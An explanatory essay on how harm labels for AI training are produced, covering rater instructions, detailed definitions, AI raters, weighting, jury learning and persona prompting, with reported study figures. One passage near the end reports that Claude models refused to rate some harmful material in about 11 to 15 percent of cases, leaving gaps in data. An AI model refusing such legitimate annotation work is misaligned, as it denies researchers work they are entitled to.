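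According to Röttger and colleagues, most datasets fall somewhere between the two. The data for Anthropic's early assistant is arguably an example. Raters used their own sense of "harmful", as in a survey, but Anthropic then trained the reward model on their choices as if they reflected a single standard.

The researchers tested the difference by giving three groups of 20 people different instructions for labeling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does.

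| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition did not agree with each other more than people giving their own views did, and the posts that divided each group were not systematically different. A definition of a sentence or two, like the one for "toxic" in Goyal and colleagues' study, may therefore leave raters relying mostly on their own concepts.

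Detailed guidelines made raters much more consistent but probably not much stricter or more lenient overall. The agreement figures imply that the less common of the two labels made up about 20 percent of answers in the own-view group and 17 percent in the guidelines group.

No set of guidelines covers every case, and raters have to fill the gaps with their own judgment. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse pool even for rule-based rating. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters seldom record which guideline they used to choose a label, and proposes storing it with the label. A developer who later narrowed one guideline could then find the labels that depended on it instead of collecting every label again.

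### AI models that apply written rules

Long rules are hard for people to keep in mind. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested whether AI models apply such rules more consistently than people do. Both work on AI security at Cisco. Their definition of harassment alone is more than 300 lines long, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples.

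Three people and three AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, read the same definitions and labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous on whether the user intended harm.

| Category | Split among people, per 1,000 | Split among AI models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
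| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The AI models had a large advantage only for non-violent crime, where the people split on about 118 of the 392 conversations and the models on about 33. For harassment, the category closest to bullying, the people split on about 17 and the models on about 15.

Berlin and Swanda also examined 91 cases in which most of the human raters disagreed with most of the models. Some raters put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, but failed to label it as non-violent crime as well. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target and political criticism of public figures, without working through the definition's criteria. The second kind of mistake is to be expected when raters' own concepts are broader than the written definition. However, the researchers who judged whether the definitions had been applied correctly had also written them.

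Longer definitions also increased agreement among the AI models. On real chatbot conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 cases with a paragraph-long definition and in 1.5 with the full one.

### Why agreement isn't enough

High agreement shows that raters understand a definition the same way, but the definition can still be bad. If a company defined harassment as any message containing the word "stupid", raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would flag friendly teasing and miss serious threats that don't contain it. AI models may also agree because they learned the same assumptions from similar training text. Berlin and Swanda chose models from different companies to reduce this problem, but that can't rule it out.

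The choice of definition can affect labels more than the choice of rater. When GPT-5.4 labeled the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of non-violent crime, its labels under any two definitions differed for 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. The three AI models that shared one definition disagreed on 84 of every 1,000. Non-violent crime is an unusually broad category, ranging from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, so definitions of other harms may differ less.

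Under rule-based rating, the people who write the rules therefore decide how broad a definition is, rather than the raters. Cisco's existing documents contradicted one another on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance could be harassment, so Berlin and Swanda had to settle the question. They also excluded hostility toward an AI and fiction with no real target, which limits the concept's horizontal breadth. They note that customers turn off a system that blocks too many legitimate conversations, so a company that sells one has a commercial reason to prefer narrow definitions.

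Röttger and colleagues see it as an advantage that written rules are visible, because people can read and object to them. But people can only do this if the company publishes the rules. Berlin and Swanda didn't release theirs, saying that people could misuse the descriptions and examples of harmful behavior.

Raters can differ in something like strictness even when they share a long definition. When the AI models still disagreed, they had often relied on different passages of the same document, and the right choice depended on how suspicious one should be of the user. The definitions specified a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted these words differently. Li and colleagues' raters faced a similar problem with the request about self-harm.

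Developers also write general principles for a model's behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains why its Claude models should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Explanations can help a model handle situations nobody foresaw, but in many of those situations the model has to decide what counts as harm, presumably using concepts it learned from pretraining text and earlier ratings.

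### Quotas and weights

A developer who wants people's own views can try to make the pool resemble some larger population. The developer can set quotas during recruitment for how many people of each kind to hire, or weight the ratings afterward so that some people's count more than others'. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the quantity to estimate as the average probability, across everyone in the population, that a person would prefer a given answer.

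The invented joke about a late coworker can show how weighting works. In group X, 70 percent prefer the cautious answer, compared with 40 percent in group Y. Suppose the population is half X and half Y, but a pool of 100 raters has 80 from X and 20 from Y.

1. Without weights, 64 percent of the pool prefers the cautious answer, as before.
2. Each rater's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. This gives 50/80, or 0.625, for X and 50/20, or 2.5, for Y.
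3. The 80 raters from X now count as 50 people, and so do the 20 from Y. The weighted share is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40, or 55 percent.

Under the earlier assumptions about training, this correction would make the trained model give the cautious answer 73 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on only 20 people. The standard error is 6.0 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for a pool with 50 people from each group. The weighted pool of 100 is therefore about as informative as a balanced pool of 62. The problem is worse with only a few raters per item: if four raters from X and one from Y judged an answer, the one from Y would determine half the result.

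Weights also can't correct for differences that nobody measured. If people from Y who join rating websites are more cautious than others from Y, and 50 percent of those who join prefer the cautious answer, the weighted share will be 60 percent instead of 55. This concern is realistic because measured traits explained very little of Prolific workers' lower moral concern for AI.

Quotas can avoid the loss of precision, but the number of groups grows quickly. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing raters across their four cultural groups as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. This would turn the 30 demographic groups in DIVE into 120, and with 20 people in each, a developer would need 2,400 raters. None of the eight datasets they reviewed balanced culture and all three demographic traits.

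### Choosing a jury

Developers can also change whose ratings count after collecting the data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would label comments they had never seen. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, divided evenly among white, Hispanic, Black and Asian American or Pacific Islander people. The system draws raters who fit this description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this many times and takes the median result as the verdict.

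The system models individuals, so it doesn't assume that everyone in a group thinks alike. A developer can see how often a different jury of the same make-up would have reached another verdict. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much a borderline label depends on the mix of people.

Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities design juries for judging toxic comments. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and they changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. These verdicts were apparently compared with those of a standard model trained on pooled ratings, so part of the change may come from the different method rather than the jury's makeup. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62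 points on average, compared with 1.05 for the standard model.

A jury can include only the kinds of people who rated the original data. If a dataset has few older conservatives, every jury that needs one will draw on the same few, and the system will have little data for predicting their views.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses simulated juries to represent populations from different historical periods, which could in principle help with ratings that concept creep has made out of date. Each simulated rater gives different weights to six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and the system estimates those weights from 20 choices. But the researchers invented the profiles for each period, so the simulation can't show how people in the past would have judged an answer.

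### Whose judgment should count

The argument for sampling the general public is that a widely used AI model may affect everyone. But a majority can outvote the people who suffer most from a kind of content. A company with users in many countries also has to decide which public to sample, since majorities in different countries can disagree, as they did over the comment about Uganda. A representative sample is also expensive, as Röttger and colleagues estimate that it would take dozens or even hundreds of raters per item.

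Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black people a central role in judging online toxicity, because they are common targets of harassment. Mistakes harm these targets, who may also recognize attacks that other people miss. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labeled harassment aimed at them.

Choosing raters from targeted groups won't always broaden a model's concept of harm, since outsiders were often stricter than group members in Suvarna and colleagues' study. Deciding who counts as a target can also be a political choice, because liberals and conservatives see different groups as vulnerable, so a jury of "those affected" could have quite different members depending on who selected it.

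Experts often know more about consequences, such as whether instructions for making a poison would work. Their knowledge helps less when people agree on what will happen but disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as harm. Experts also disagree with one another, as the two official definitions of trauma show.

Users have a good claim to decide what upsets them. Someone with a phobia might want a chatbot to avoid a subject that most people find harmless, and a crime novelist might want it to be less careful about violence. That claim is much weaker when the harm would be to someone else. The person who asks for the joke wants to read it aloud, but the coworker it mocks would be humiliated and has no say in the conversation.

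A developer could use different judges for different content, such as experts for dangerous instructions and users for material that affects only themselves. Developers can already do something similar with Gordon and colleagues' system, such as adding religious people to the jury when a comment is about religion. The developer would still have to decide which category each request belongs to, and people with broad concepts of harm may see effects on others in requests that people with narrow concepts consider private.

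### Predicting one person's ratings

Li and colleagues used their 150 chatbot requests to test how well AI models can learn an individual's concept of harm. They gave each model 100 of the requests with one person's ratings and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. For comparison, the models also made predictions from all participants' average ratings. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

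| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| Everyone's average ratings | 0.254 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings | 0.196 |

Predictions using a person's own ratings had 23 percent less error than those using the average ratings. They were still off by about 20 points on the original 100-point scale, and the newer GPT-5 did no better (0.195). The written summaries were less useful, even though a model had produced them from the same person's ratings. A description such as "cares about privacy and distrusts authority" may leave out much of what determines someone's judgments.

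Part of the gain may come from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made predictions of toxicity ratings far more accurate. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate strictness from the kinds of content each person finds harmful. One could test how much strictness matters by adjusting the average-based predictions for each person's strictness and seeing how much of the 23 percent gain remained. If most of it disappeared, personalization would help a chatbot set someone's threshold for harm but not choose between two answers, because a person's strictness affects the ratings of both about equally.

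Few users would rate 100 requests before using a chatbot, but Li and colleagues found that choosing the examples strategically helps when there are only a few. Some AI models also refuse to rate some harmful material. Claude Opus 4 refused in about 15 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 11 percent, so a developer could lack predictions for some of the requests where harm matters most.

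### AI models told to answer as a group

Developers could save money by telling an AI model to answer as, say, a Black woman or a person over 50. This works only if the instruction changes the model's ratings in the same way that the group's ratings differ from other people's.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 openly available models. They compared the models' ratings of Reddit comments, workplace emails and tweets with those of people from each group. The table covers the 12 models that developers had trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. It shows how far each group's average rating was from everyone's average and how far the instruction moved the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

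| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: models' shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: models' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman clearly raised the models' offensiveness ratings. All five instructions raised the models' politeness ratings, including the one for Asian people, although Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average.

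Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instructions generally push ratings in one direction, whatever the group's real view. Their results support this more clearly for politeness than for offensiveness. They say that offensiveness ratings rise regardless of the group, but their figures show small decreases for white people and men. This pattern looks more like a stereotype that women and minorities take offense easily.

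Naming a group in the instructions often made the models worse at representing it. On offensiveness, the match with Black raters fell by 0.074 on a scale where 1 is perfect, more than for any other single trait. Larger models responded no better to the instructions than smaller ones. Among models without the extra training to follow instructions, however, naming a group improved the match for every group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suggest that this training may have caused the uneven results.

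Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, also found that such instructions can shift ratings systematically in the wrong direction. They used eight models to estimate the average ratings of three age groups and calculated a confidence interval for each estimate. The intervals should have contained the group's real average at least 90 percent of the time. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness as a member of the group, they did so only 13 percent of the time, barely more than the 12 percent without a persona. An AI model can produce many consistent ratings, which makes its estimate look precise even when it is wrong.

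Both studies took their human ratings of offensiveness and politeness from the same collection, POPQUORN, so they are not independent evidence about either. Only about 260 people rated its comments for offensiveness, and 65 of them were not white, so the real group differences are uncertain. In Mehrotra and colleagues' sample of 1,000 ratings, men found the comments more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58 out of 5), whereas Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no difference in a larger set.

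Personas can mislead partly because AI models exaggerate how much a person's background affects their answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared AI answers with those of real European survey respondents with the same background. Background accounted for 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, but 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. The questions weren't about harm, but the same exaggeration would be particularly misleading in harm ratings, where demographics explain only a small part of how strict people are.

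### When AI estimates are useful

Some results are more favorable to demographic instructions. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tried every combination of the traits available in five datasets. For toxicity, four of five small models agreed better with people when the instruction included one to three traits. The largest gain was for Mistral, whose agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the instruction included the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. Agreement on offensiveness and politeness mostly didn't improve. The toxicity gains may be partly luck, because eight traits allow 255 combinations, and the best of so many would probably beat the plain instruction even if none helped.

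Models without a persona may not favor any group much. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models with human raters in four datasets. The models were at most about 5 percent more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and the favored group changed from dataset to dataset. The level of disagreement among people about an item predicted whether a model would agree with them far better than their demographic group did. Brown and colleagues conclude that it is not a substantial concern that AI raters might neglect particular groups. But studies of human raters show that similar agreement on average doesn't rule out large differences on particular kinds of content.

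An AI model can also estimate what share of a group would call a comment toxic, instead of pretending to be a member. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group. A single AI estimate of women's ratings was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

Three to five labels are common in harm datasets, but they are a low standard. If a group is evenly divided over a comment, the average of four yes/no labels has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The AI estimates became less accurate for smaller and more specific groups. Having the model reason before answering could make its estimates worse, because it tended to apply its own criteria for toxicity instead of estimating what people would say. Amin and colleagues add that accuracy may not be enough in high-stakes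 decisions, where the people affected may have a right to take part.

AI ratings may be most useful when developers combine them with a smaller number of human ratings. In Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment, the model rated everything, and the researchers used about 200 human ratings to estimate and correct its errors for each group. The resulting intervals contained the real average 95 percent of the time. For people over 50, the average error on offensiveness fell from 28 percentage points when the model was given a persona to about 5 with the correction.

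The researchers also tried collecting more human ratings from groups for which the model seemed least accurate. They then gave less weight to ratings that were more likely to be collected, much as the weighted pool did with raters from X. This reduced the error for people over 50 only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, and the average error across the three age groups was higher than with random selection (6.0 against 3.9). Most of the benefit therefore came from having human ratings at all.

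An AI model might also help a developer decide which items need a more diverse set of raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably predict the verdicts of their four cultural groups. They then trained models to distinguish items that all the groups considered safe from disputed items, which only one group considered unsafe. The better model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines the share of disputed items a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Flagging every item would have scored about 0.67, since half of the items were disputed. The researchers estimate that only about a tenth of items in ordinary data are disputed in this way, so a larger share of the model's flags would be false alarms there.
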